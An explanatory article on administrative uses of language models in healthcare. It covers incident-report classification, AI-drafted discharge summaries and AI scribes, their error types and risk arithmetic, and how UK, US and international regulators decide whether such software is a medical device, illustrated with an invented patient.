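# Administrative uses of language models in healthcare and why they are rated lower risk

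## Administrative tasks and how language models do them

Staff in hospitals and general practices write a great deal about every patient, and they now use large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for some of that writing. In an administrative use, the software records, sorts, summarises or reformats existing information, and its makers do not intend it to add clinical judgement. Diagnostic support is software meant to suggest or rank possible diagnoses or ways to manage them. Regulators and many clinicians rate administrative uses as lower risk than diagnostic support, though whether they are right depends a good deal on what the tasks involve.

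### One patient and her paperwork

Mrs Harker, an invented patient, is 81 and goes into an English hospital with pneumonia. On her second night she gets up to use the toilet, gets dizzy and falls, bruising her hip. An X-ray shows no fracture. A doctor prescribes 2.5 milligrams of liquid morphine for the pain. The nurse misreads the unit and draws up 2.5 millilitres, which contains 5 milligrams at the usual strength, so Mrs Harker gets double the prescribed dose. She sleeps heavily until noon but comes to no lasting harm. Doctors then find that her blood pressure drops when she stands, so they stop her blood pressure tablet, amlodipine. On the fifth day they send her home and ask her general practitioner (GP) to check her blood pressure within two weeks.

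The nurse files two incident reports, one for the fall and one for the morphine. An incident report is a staff member's account of something that harmed or could have harmed a patient. *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification* (Chen, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual form, which has fixed fields for the type of event, the level of harm, the date and the place, followed by a free-text account. Most of its readers, such as risk managers and patient safety analysts, never met Mrs Harker and are looking for patterns across the hospital. The free text gives the sequence of events and the reasons behind them, which the fixed fields lack, but according to *Structuring medication safety narratives* it is notoriously hard to analyse at scale.

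Someone also has to re-sort the reports, because staff pick event types inconsistently. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that found a quarter of reports under vague headings such as "other". England's national system took in about 2.3 million reports in the year to March 2022. Wong, Gong and Ushiro (2025) note in *A pathway from fragmentation to interoperability through standards-based enterprise architecture* that falls and medication errors are among the frequent types, and that hospitals and countries share no scheme for describing such events, so a label can be correct only under the local rules.

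When Mrs Harker leaves, a junior doctor writes her discharge summary, the document that tells the next clinician what happened in hospital and what needs to happen next. The doctor works from five days of notes, drug charts and test results. Her GP mainly needs to know that the hospital has stopped her amlodipine and that she is due a blood pressure check. A plain-language rewrite presents the same document for Mrs Harker and whoever helps her at home. "Amlodipine discontinued owing to postural hypotension" becomes "We have stopped your blood pressure tablet because it may have made you dizzy when you stood up."

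Ten days later she sees her GP, who uses an AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the note or letter. UK regulators call it ambient voice technology. The GP's colleagues will read the note at her next visit. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that GPs also use scribes for referral documents and messages to patients. The GP has to read and correct any of this text before it enters the patient's record. This step is called clinician review, and NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user responsible for it.

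### Putting a report in a category

Developers train a language model on huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. This training is also enough for many other tasks, including classification, if someone writes a suitable prompt (the text the model receives as input). *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) distinguishes "few-shot" prompts, which include worked examples, from "zero-shot" prompts, which include none. For the morphine incident, the prompt would contain an instruction to decide whether the report describes a medication error, the permitted categories with the rules for each, and the nurse's account. The model would respond with one of the permitted labels, and the software would store it.

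Most of the human effort goes into writing the classification rules. In *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* (2026), Krifors, Beskow and colleagues, working in the Swedish region of Västmanland, built a prompt from hospital pharmacists' guidelines and previously unwritten rules of thumb. The model, OpenAI's o4-mini, first separated medication-related reports from the rest, and a further step sorted the medication-related reports into eight categories, including prescription, preparation and administration. The second step is difficult in cases like Mrs Harker's. Her nurse drew up the wrong volume of morphine and then gave it to her, so the error could be classed as either preparation or administration.

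To find such doubtful cases, Krifors and colleagues ran the prompt repeatedly on each report and followed each run with another prompt to criticise the answer, which gave six labels per report. They suggest accepting the result if at least five labels agree and otherwise sending the report to a person.

Some sorting needs more than one reading of the text. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a legal question, whether an event is among the 29 kinds that Minnesota requires hospitals to report. The models could label an event reportable, non-reportable or uncertain. In some test cases a deciding fact was missing and the model could ask for it; in others the facts were complete but the policy was ambiguous. Suppose a rule covers only falls that cause serious injury, and the nurse filed Mrs Harker's fall before the X-ray came back. The model should then ask for the X-ray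 result, because any immediate answer would be a guess.

Researchers score classifiers against labels that experts have assigned, using four measures:

- Concordance is the share of cases in which the model gives the same label as the expert reference. If the pharmacists and the model both label the morphine report a medication error, that is one match.
- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags. A model that passes over the morphine report loses sensitivity.
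- Specificity is the share of non-cases that the model correctly leaves unflagged. A model that flags the fall report as a medication error, merely because the nurse listed Mrs Harker's tablets in it, loses specificity.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. If the model flags both of Mrs Harker's reports and only the morphine one is a medication error, the value for that pair is 50%.

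Positive predictive value falls when true cases are rare, and in this field they often are. Krifors and colleagues put medication errors at 5–6% of the roughly 13,000 incidents that staff in Västmanland record each year. If 500 of 10,000 reports (5%) were medication errors, a hypothetical classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 450 of them, along with 475 of the other 9,500 reports. Its positive predictive value would be 450 ÷ (450 + 475), or about 49%, so just over half of the flagged reports a pharmacist reviewed would be false alarms. If half of all reports were medication errors, the same classifier's positive predictive value would be about 95%.

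Concordance does not show this. The imaginary classifier agrees with the experts on 9,475 reports out of 10,000, almost 95%. Software that never flagged anything would score slightly higher, at exactly 95%, and would miss every wrong dose. False alarms also lead staff to stop paying attention to the flags. Han and colleagues raise that worry about models that lean towards "reportable" whenever the policy is unclear.

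### Writing a summary

Summarising uses the same kind of prediction but produces a much longer output. The software puts the notes, drug chart and test results into a prompt, with instructions about headings, length and the intended reader. The model then generates the summary a word or part of a word at a time, and each piece depends on the record and on everything generated so far. The summary is new text, even when every statement in it is accurate. An AI scribe must first turn speech into a transcript. If it transcribes a word incorrectly, the draft can match the transcript and still misreport the conversation.

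A classifier can fail only by choosing the wrong item from a short list. If the options are eight medication categories and "not medication-related", each report has eight possible wrong answers, and anyone who knows the right one can see a mistake at once. A discharge summary might contain thirty statements, any of which could be wrong, and it could also leave out something it should include. There is no single correct version to compare it with, since two good doctors would write different summaries. A reviewer has to check each statement against the record and then search the record for anything missing, which is slow.

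A hallucination is a statement in the output that the source record does not support. Mrs Harker's summary would contain one if it included an instruction for her GP to continue morphine at home, because nobody had prescribed it beyond the ward. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a similar case collected by Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, in which an AI scribe recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

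An omission is relevant information in the source that the output leaves out, such as the blood pressure check that Mrs Harker's GP is supposed to do. In a real example from Stanciuc, a summary left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

Omitting a single word can make a record false. In another of the watchdog's cases, a test result had read "null demyelination", but the scribe left out "null", so the patient was told of nerve damage that the test had not found. The same error in Mrs Harker's notes would turn "no fracture" into "fracture".

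Researchers classify these errors differently, which makes their counts hard to compare. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* separates inaccuracies from hallucinations, so it would probably count a summary that gave Mrs Harker's prescribed dose as 5 milligrams as inaccurate, while the broader definition makes it a hallucination. A review, *Large language models in healthcare*, instead counts clinically consequential omissions as hallucinations, and warns that leaving out a contraindication, a reason a patient must not have a treatment, may do as much harm as inventing something.

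Omissions are the harder of these errors to define, because a summary leaves out nearly everything on purpose. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* counts missing information as an omission only if it was clinically salient and necessary for safe and effective care. Someone must therefore decide, for example, that a blood pressure check matters and a patient's untouched breakfast does not. This is a clinical decision, though usually an easy one, so it doesn't quite fit a task defined as excluding clinical judgement.

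Errors can also carry over from one document to the next. The plain-language rewrite is normally based on the discharge summary. If the summary omits the blood pressure check, a faithful rewrite will omit it too, and a reviewer who compares only those two documents will not notice the omission.

### The same patient with diagnostic support

Suppose the hospital also ran diagnostic support on Mrs Harker's notes the morning after her fall. It might rank possible causes, such as a drop in blood pressure brought on by amlodipine, dehydration from the infection, or an irregular heartbeat. It might also advise stopping the amlodipine and recording her heart rhythm. No one had written any of this down at that point, so her doctor could not check it by rereading the notes and would have to work through the medical reasoning or wait for a test. The discharge summary also mentions stopping amlodipine,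 but it reports a decision that doctors have already made and that a reader can look up.

The public seems to make a similar distinction. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports that people are generally more comfortable with AI scribes doing routine documentation than with functions that seem to involve clinical judgement.

A single product can do both administrative work and diagnostic support. Of the 216 current users who told Derksen and colleagues how they used their scribes, 20 (9%) had used them to interpret symptoms, suggest possible diagnoses or cross-check treatment plans. If Mrs Harker's GP asks the scribe why she fell, the scribe provides diagnostic support when it answers. Healthwatch also describes scribes starting to draft hospital discharge letters, which is still administrative, and to prompt staff to arrange follow-up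 tests, which is much harder to classify that way.

### How widely staff use these tools

According to Stanciuc, 27 AI scribes were in use across the NHS in England in August 2026. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) announced a national registry of 19 suppliers in January. By 8 October, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30, though a listing does not mean that any hospital or practice uses the product.

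Estimates of how many doctors use AI scribes vary a lot. Derksen and colleagues found that 40% of the 598 UK GPs they surveyed were current users. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports 14% of 1,003 in a survey from August 2025. Some of the gap may be due to growth in use, and some to who chose to respond.

The American Medical Association surveyed US physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. In the survey, 30% reported using AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% to summarise charts, compared with 17% for help with diagnosis.

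Using language models to sort incident reports seems to be at a much earlier stage. AI Sweden's *Large language models to analyze healthcare incidents* (2026) describes Västmanland's work as part of a national project with other regions, including Västra Götaland and Skåne, to develop the technology and the data sharing it needs.

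## Why administrative uses are thought to carry less risk

### Who rates them lower

Much of the UK evidence on how people rate these tools comes from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up this independent advisory body in September 2025. According to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people over a year.

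Some of that evidence came from three small online workshops that National Voices, a coalition of health charities, ran for the Commission in March 2026. The 26 participants discussed an AI scribe, a triage and booking system, and diagnostic AI. They came from three groups: 11 were aged 16 to 25, nine were unpaid carers and six had a learning disability. They generally found administrative uses more acceptable than tools that influence diagnosis, triage or treatment. When asked what made a tool acceptable, they pointed to the consequences of an error, the chance of detecting and correcting it, and who would be harmed.

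A larger poll gave much the same ranking. In December 2025 Ipsos surveyed 2,214 UK adults for the Health Foundation, the charity that was the Commission's research partner. Support was highest for administrative tasks and lowest for triage and prioritisation. Removing human oversight lowered support for every use, especially the higher-risk clinical ones.

NHS staff and the public both support AI slightly more for administrative tasks than for patient care. In mid-2024 the Health Foundation polled 1,292 NHS staff and 7,200 members of the public. Among staff, 81% supported AI for administrative tasks and 76% for patient care, compared with 61% and 54% of the public, according to Digital Health's *Majority of NHS staff support use of AI, finds the Health Foundation* (2024). The charity repeated the survey in 2025, with 2,000 staff and 8,000 members of the public, for *Attitudes to technology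 and AI in health care* (2026). Public sentiment towards AI had improved modestly since 2024, mainly because more people supported administrative uses.

If regulators match scrutiny to risk, a tool with a low rating will get less of it. In *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026), 78 people in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff spent several workshops discussing how regulation ought to work. They put accuracy and oversight ahead of faster adoption, as Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports, and supported quicker routes to market for lower-risk tools. The government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations in October, according to Robinson (2026), in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*.

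These answers all measure how comfortable people are with a use of AI, which is a poor guide to how much harm it could do. Most of the 32 UK studies of public attitudes that the Health Foundation reviewed were about hypothetical uses. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) is less comfortable than the public. In *Our response to the National Commission recommendations on safe adoption*, HSSIB announced an investigation into ambient voice technology in hospitals, which it called a good example of AI accelerating with "patient safety implications not fully understood".

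In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI jointly published guidance on AI. The law firm Baker Donelson discusses that guidance in *AI Governance in Health Care* and treats human review of "patient-impacting" AI as a baseline for governance. A hospital that sorted its tools by patient impact would get different groups from one that separated administrative from diagnostic software. A tool that writes discharge summaries would be grouped with the diagnostic tools, because a summary affects a patient's care as soon as the GP acts on it, but a tool that produces a yearly count of falls probably would not.

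### The argument in five premises

People who rate administrative uses as lower risk tend to give one or two reasons. The full argument has five premises:

1. The output restates what the record already contains.
2. An error is less severe, or further from the patient, than an error in diagnostic support.
3. A clinician checks the output before anyone relies on it.
4. The check is easy, because the source is at hand.
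5. Someone can correct a mistake later.

Each reason has good arguments behind it but has trouble accounting for some ordinary errors. The errors described below are invented, as is Mrs Harker.

### Restating the record

Software that only moves facts between documents can go wrong in fewer ways than diagnostic support, because its statements only have to match the record. When a hospital's summary for a GP includes "amlodipine stopped", that information is already in the hospital's notes. Diagnostic support makes new claims, which might be wrong for reasons that no one on the ward has considered.

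People who work with these products make a similar distinction. In February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop on language models with delegates from regulators, the NHS, industry and universities. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the delegates' views, which are not the agency's policy. The delegates felt that a model giving definitive new information, such as telling users that they have a disease, would probably count as a medical device.

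Now suppose the hospital first treats Mrs Harker's pneumonia with amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and her lips swell. Staff switch her to another antibiotic and record a new penicillin allergy. The software drafts a summary that names the second antibiotic but leaves out the reaction. Every statement in it is true and comes from the record. Next winter her GP, who doesn't know about the allergy, prescribes amoxicillin for a chest infection.

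The error here is in choosing what to include, which is most of what summarising involves. The GP reads the summary instead of the notes, and so doesn't see the allergy. The workshop delegates also used allergies as an example when they discussed whether the risk of a summarising error depends on what the software is summarising. The premise works well for transcribing or copying but rather badly for summarising.

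### Severity and distance from the patient

A GP, a pharmacist or a relative usually sees a faulty summary before it can harm a patient, and each of them knows something that could expose the mistake. A diagnostic suggestion, by contrast, reaches the doctor while they are deciding what to do, and a wrong one can lead to a needless operation or a missed stroke.

There is a little evidence on how serious the errors are. *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* describes a test of an AI scribe on 11 simulated patient visits. The researchers found 66 errors and rated 55% of them as low in clinical significance, 45% as moderate and none as high. They also examined chatbots' answers to 27 medical queries from patients and found 45 errors, a quarter of which were of high significance.

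That only partly supports the premise, because a chatbot for patients is not diagnostic support for doctors, and the sample is small. Even if the errors were independent of one another, finding no high-significance error among 66 would be compatible with a true share of about 4%. The scribe also made six errors per visit, nearly three of them moderate, while the chatbots made fewer than two per query, including fewer than one of at least moderate significance. A visit is longer than a query, so the comparison is rough, but the scribe made more errors of at least moderate significance per use, even though its errors were milder overall.

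An administrative error can also reach a patient in only a few steps. Suppose a patient takes 5 milligrams a day of prednisolone, a steroid, for a long-standing inflammatory condition, but her discharge summary gives the dose as 50. Doctors do prescribe 50 milligrams for some severe flare-ups, so the mistake isn't obvious. Her GP practice copies the dose onto her repeat prescription, and within days she is taking ten times the proper amount, which can raise her blood sugar and leave her confused.

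### The clinician's check

An AI draft has no effect until a clinician accepts it, and the clinician has often just seen the patient. Across the 32 studies that the Health Foundation reviewed, people named human oversight more consistently than any other condition for accepting AI.

Doctors review diagnostic suggestions too, so review can make administrative uses safer than diagnostic ones only if clinicians catch a larger share of the errors in paperwork. That depends largely on whether paperwork really is easy to check.

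Some errors in administrative text are easy to check. A doctor can find out whether a patient takes 5 or 50 milligrams of prednisolone by looking at the drug chart. This takes seconds, and any colleague would get the same answer. A chart could not confirm or rule out a suggested cause for the patient's fall so quickly.

The missing allergy is harder to notice, because the doctor would have to remember the reaction or reread five days of notes, which is the work the hospital bought the software to avoid. Omissions like this made up 83% of the scribe's errors in the simulated visits. A scribe's source is a conversation, and by the end of a clinic the GP may have only a memory of it and the software's own transcript to check the note against.

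Sometimes no clinician checks the model's output. Krifors and colleagues suggest a scheme for incident reports in which a person would see only the reports where the model's repeated answers disagree too much.

Clinicians doubt their own vigilance when using AI. In February and March 2026 the Commission held discussions with 117 participants from 31 healthcare organisations, who warned that staff may trust AI too much when they are short of time and that less experienced colleagues may not feel able to challenge it. Baker Donelson also warns that clinicians often fail to detect or correct AI errors.

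### Correcting mistakes later

Records are easy to amend, whereas an unnecessary operation cannot be undone. If a GP doubts the steroid dose in a discharge summary, the practice can ring the ward and the hospital can issue a new summary. Mislabelling an incident report seems to matter even less, because analysts mostly read these reports in bulk, and one wrong label among thousands barely changes a yearly total.

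Suppose, though, that Mrs Harker's fall had broken her hip. The nurse filed the report that night, before the X-ray, and wrote that there was no obvious injury. The software classifies the fall as harmless, which is reasonable given what the nurse wrote. Staff at this hospital investigate falls that cause fractures but not harmless ones, so nobody reopens the report or learns that the call bell beside her bed was broken. A month later the bell still doesn't work, and another patient in the same bed tries to reach the toilet without help.

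Someone has to notice a mistake before it can be corrected, and a misfiled report gives no one a reason to look for it. A wrong diagnosis is in one way easier to catch, because a patient on the wrong treatment often fails to get better, which leads the doctor to reconsider.

### Risk per use and total risk

A simple formula shows what the five premises can and cannot establish:

expected harm = uses × error rate × share of errors missed in review × share of missed errors that cause harm

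Software that only restates the record should have a low error rate. If clinicians can easily check its output, a smaller share of errors should get through. Those that do should be less likely to cause harm if they are mild, far removed from the patient or can still be corrected later. These reasons all concern the risk of each use and don't account for the number of uses.

The figures in this example are invented:

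| | Diagnostic tool | Summarising tool |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate | 5% (50 errors) | 2% (2,000 errors) |
| Share missed in review | 50% (25 errors) | 30% (600 errors) |
| Share of missed errors that cause harm | 20% | 1% |
| Expected harms | 5 | 6 |
| Risk per use | 1 in 200 | about 1 in 16,700 |

The summarising tool does better on every rate, as the premises imply. Each use is about 83 times less likely to cause harm, but the tool still causes more harm overall because staff use it a hundred times as often. The totals would be equal if staff made about 83,000 summaries.

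Each administrative use can therefore be lower risk even if the total risk across all uses is not. Mrs Harker should consider the risk per use when deciding whether to mind that software drafted her summary, but a hospital needs the total to decide where its safety staff should spend their time. Delegates at the MHRA workshop also noted that an error rate that looks low before launch can still put many patients at risk once a product is widely used.

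The expected harms would double to 12 if 2% of missed summary errors caused harm instead of 1%, or if tired reviewers missed 60% of errors instead of 30%. The share of missed errors that cause harm is probably the hardest of the four numbers to measure, because someone has to follow an error through to a patient.

The formula also ignores severity, counting a missed stroke and a repeated blood test as one harm each. It allows only one error per use, although the simulated scribe made six per visit. It also has no baseline for comparison, even though doctors who write summaries by hand forget allergies too. If the software leads to six harms per 100,000 summaries, it has prevented two if doctors' own summaries would have led to eight, but added two if they would have led to four. The diagnostic tool needs a baseline as well, because it might find illnesses that doctors would have missed.

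### How regulators grade medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, published a way of grading software in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). The grade depends on how much the software's information matters to a healthcare decision and how serious the patient's situation is.

The Forum defines three levels of significance:

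- Information to *treat or diagnose* leads to immediate or near-term action.
- Information that *drives clinical management* guides the next test or treatment, for example by helping with a diagnosis or picking up early signs of disease.
- Information that *informs clinical management* does not trigger immediate or near-term action. This level includes setting out treatment options and "aggregating relevant information".

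A situation is critical if accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. In a serious situation, accuracy is vital to avoid unnecessary interventions, or timely treatment is important to limit irreversible harm, but minutes and hours do not usually matter. In a non-serious one, accuracy is important without being critical. Together these give four categories, with IV the highest:

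| Role of the information | Non-serious situation | Serious situation | Critical situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs management | I | I | II |
| Drives management | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

In the Forum's examples, software that analyses brain images to guide treatment of an acute stroke is in Category IV. Software that analyses heart rate data to help a clinician diagnose an irregular rhythm is in Category II, and software that stores old blood pressure readings for later review is in Category I.

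A tool that summarises records seems to aggregate information, so if it counted as a medical device it would belong in the top row, usually in Category I. But the Forum associates critical situations with fragile patients and life-threatening illness, and an 81-year-old with pneumonia could easily qualify. A summarising tool for patients like Mrs Harker would then be in Category II, the same as the heart rhythm software. Even the top row may understate the risk, because it is meant for information that nobody will act on soon, and GPs change prescriptions within days of reading a discharge summary.

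The grid mostly reflects what a wrong output could do to a patient, which is closest to the last term of the harm formula. It does not account for the number of uses or the clinician's check. The Forum lists the user's ability to detect an error as an influence on safety, but does not use it to set the category.

The Forum went further in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), a supplement to the grid. It describes risk in the usual way, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. But regulators and makers have no agreed method for estimating how often software will fail, so the Forum suggests assuming that it will, by setting the probability of failure to 1. It also advises grading software before counting any risk controls, and clinician review is arguably one of those. In the invented example, an assessor who set both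 the error rate and the share missed to 100% would compare 20% with 1%. The diagnostic tool would still be riskier per use, but that result would no longer depend on the premises about checking.

The supplement also weakens the argument that administrative uses carry less risk because they are further from patient care. IMDRF tells assessors to consider indirect harm from wrong, late or missing information, and the dropped allergy would count as missing.

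The grid covers only software that is already a medical device, so it does not give administrative software a low grade. A summarising tool with no medical purpose in law falls outside every category, including Category I. Whether a tool gets a category depends on a legal test of its intended purpose, which is what the maker says the product is for.

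## How regulators separate administrative software from medical devices

### The legal test

In Great Britain, medical device law applies to software only if it has a medical purpose, and the maker's claims largely determine that purpose. According to the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), the relevant claims are those in the labelling, instructions for use and promotional material, including websites and adverts. A product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, prevent, monitor, treat or alleviate disease. American and EU law also start from the maker's intention, but they set different boundaries for what counts as a medical device.

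Software is not a medical device just because a hospital uses it. A doctor may consult a digitised textbook to work out a diagnosis, but software that only reproduces the textbook has no medical purpose of its own. The MHRA takes the same view of software that summarises a meeting between clinical experts, even if the summary helps them decide what to do. Whether the software contains a language model does not determine its status either.

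Mistakes and misuse do not by themselves change a product's purpose. If Mrs Harker's scribe added a made-up instruction to continue morphine at home, the note would contain treatment advice, but the maker never intended the scribe to give any. Some GPs surveyed by Derksen and colleagues had used their scribes to suggest diagnoses, but that alone would not make the scribes medical devices.

A disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" does not exempt software from medical device law if the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. The MHRA also expects manufacturers to reduce the risks of hallucination and foreseeable misuse through design, and it ranks warnings as the weakest protection.

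It isn't clear what happens if the maker of an administrative product ignores that expectation. *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, notes that the MHRA has no jurisdiction over software that is not a medical device, but suggests two possible consequences. The MHRA might treat a scribe that does far more than its stated purpose as carrying an implied medical claim, which would make it a medical device. Or the maker might breach an NHS safety standard and lose the right to supply NHS organisations.

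### What device status requires

The maker of a medical device must register it with the MHRA, hold evidence that it meets the legal requirements and monitor it after sale. Makers of Class I devices, the lowest class, declare compliance themselves, but an independent organisation approved by the MHRA must certify devices in Class IIa and above.

British rules put most software in Class I by default. Software moves up to Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis". The MHRA interprets this term broadly to include software that provides a diagnosis by itself or supplies decisive information for one, and software whose maker claims it can support a clinician in diagnostic tasks.

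According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, a device maker must continue to investigate and correct problems after sale and send the MHRA periodic reports. It must also report serious incidents, meaning events that directly or indirectly led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health.

The word "indirectly" matters for paperwork such as the summary in the invented case of the missing penicillin allergy, which could harm Mrs Harker only through her GP's prescription. If she had a severe reaction to the amoxicillin, the maker of the summarising software would have to report it to the MHRA only if the software were a medical device.

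Administrative software still has to meet other rules before the NHS can use it. The clinical safety standard DCB0129 requires suppliers to assess the safety of any digital product for the NHS in England, whether or not it is a medical device. A companion standard, DCB0160, requires the hospital or practice that installs the product to keep a log of hazards, write a safety case and plan how to monitor the product.

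| | Not a device | Class I | Class IIa or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check under device law before sale | None | Maker's own declaration | Independent certification |
| Maker must report serious incidents to the MHRA | No | Yes | Yes |
| NHS clinical safety standards apply in England | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Classifying software as a Class I device rather than a non-device therefore adds no independent check before sale. It does place legal duties on the maker, and it gives the MHRA a reason to be told about harm and the power to act on it.

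### The American exclusions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. In 2016, Congress narrowed the definition of a device through the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The first exclusion, section 520(o)(1)(A), covers software "intended for administrative support of a health care facility". The FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator* quotes the statute's examples, which include billing information, appointment schedules, business analytics, admissions, information about patient populations and laboratory workflow.

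Most of these tasks concern running a hospital. HIT Consultant (2025) gives similar examples of administrative AI, such as detecting billing fraud or automating prior authorisation, in which an insurer approves treatment in advance. A discharge summary doesn't fit easily among them, because it tells a GP how to look after a particular patient.

Section 520(o)(1)(E) offers such software another way out. It excludes some clinical decision support, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it. The FDA issued this guidance on 29 January, replacing a version only three weeks old. Software must meet all four of these conditions to escape device status:

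1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. Its maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. Its maker intends it to support or make recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
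4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for any recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

A single blood pressure reading in Mrs Harker's notes is medical information under the second condition. A continuous recording of her heart rhythm is a pattern, so software that analysed it would fail the first condition.

The FDA gives discharge papers as an example under the third condition. Software can gather possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up instructions after an operation for a professional to use in assembling the papers. It can also recommend an assessment before the patient leaves, such as a pain check. In the United States, software can therefore make suggestions during discharge without being a device, provided it meets the other conditions.

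The exclusion also extends well beyond administrative software, and much of what it covers is diagnostic support in the ordinary sense. The FDA's examples include software that analyses a patient's symptoms and gives a doctor a prioritised list of diagnostic tests. The software normally has to offer options, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In the United States, then, a product that is not a device is not necessarily administrative.

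Of these rules, the fourth condition is closest to the premise that clinicians can easily check the output. The FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language which information the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in testing. The software should also alert the user to missing or corrupted data. The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet the condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

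One reason for this is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The FDA describes two errors it can cause. A professional may follow bad advice, or may fail to act because the software did not prompt them, as when a GP forgets a patient's blood pressure check because the summary left it out. But the condition covers only what the maker intends the professional to be able to do, so a product that lets doctors check its advice can meet the condition even if tired doctors often don't check.

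The exclusion does not cover software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers, which the FDA considers a device. Software that only rewords a doctor's instructions in plain language would probably not count as making recommendations. If it added advice that no clinician had given, such as an exercise to prevent falls, it probably would. The FDA may still choose not to enforce the rules against some lower-risk products for patients.

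Software outside the FDA's authority is still regulated. HIT Consultant lists the Department of Health and Human Services, the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities among the bodies that oversee it. Chambers and Partners' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026) describes a patchwork of device, privacy and consumer protection law, with no dedicated AI statute.

### The British reversal

Great Britain has had two official interpretations of the same law in little more than a year. Bristows traces the confusion to ambiguous guidance on digital mental health products that the MHRA published in February 2025. NHS England then issued *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* on 27 April 2025.

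HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) quotes NHS England's guidance that products that only produce transcripts are "likely not medical devices". Under the same guidance, products that use generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify as a medical device", and their makers would have to register them with the MHRA.

NHS England hardened its position in June 2025. It told practices not to use products that failed to meet NHS standards, in a notice passed on by SSLMCs, a group of local committees representing GPs. Any product that summarised consultations needed at least Class I status. According to the Royal College of Physicians, suppliers also needed Class I registration to join the NHS registry of scribes.

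The MHRA took the opposite view on 29 July 2026. In a joint letter with NHS England, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), it announced that products intended solely to transcribe and summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. NHS England removed its own account of device law from its guidance and now refers readers to the MHRA's.

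The regulations date from 2002, and the reversal comes from a different reading of them. NHS England had classed scribes as medical devices because they summarise. The MHRA considers what the summary is for, and it regards documenting a consultation as an administrative purpose.

### The MHRA's nine examples

Most of the detail in the MHRA's guidance is in its nine hypothetical examples of products. All nine are types of ambient voice technology, and a clinician reviews the output in the first five.

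| Example | What the product does | Device? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcribes a consultation | No |
| 2 | Summarises a consultation | No |
| 3 | Arranges details from a consultation into forms such as medication lists | No |
| 4 | Suggests clinical codes for terms used in a consultation | No |
| 5 | Drafts a discharge summary or letter from records and transcripts | No |
| 6 | Summarises a consultation and offers "generated insights", such as possible diagnoses | Yes |
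| 7 | Summarises a consultation, with a claim that it guides diagnosis and treatment | Yes |
| 8 | Saves transcripts without review, then chooses and orders follow-up tests | Yes |
| 9 | Drafts a report from dictation and test results, and suggests diagnoses | Yes |

Examples 3 and 4 show how close a product can come to clinical judgement without becoming a medical device. The product in Example 3 can remind a clinician about data that may be missing. The software in Example 4 can suggest a code only for something that someone mentioned. If Mrs Harker's GP says "postural hypotension", it can suggest the code for that condition. If the GP says only that her blood pressure drops when she stands, software that inferred the condition would no longer fit the example.

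Example 5 matters most for hospitals because it covers discharge summaries. The software can take information from the patient's electronic record and from conversations. It must not "derive or recommend any new information" to influence the clinician's decisions, and a clinician must review and edit the draft.

Under this approach, the same sentence can be administrative in one product and medical in another. "Please check blood pressure within two weeks" is existing information if Mrs Harker's doctor wrote it in the notes. If the software generated it because she had stopped taking amlodipine, as its maker designed it to do, it would be a suggested follow-up of the kind in Example 6. The GP who received the summary could not tell from the text which it was.

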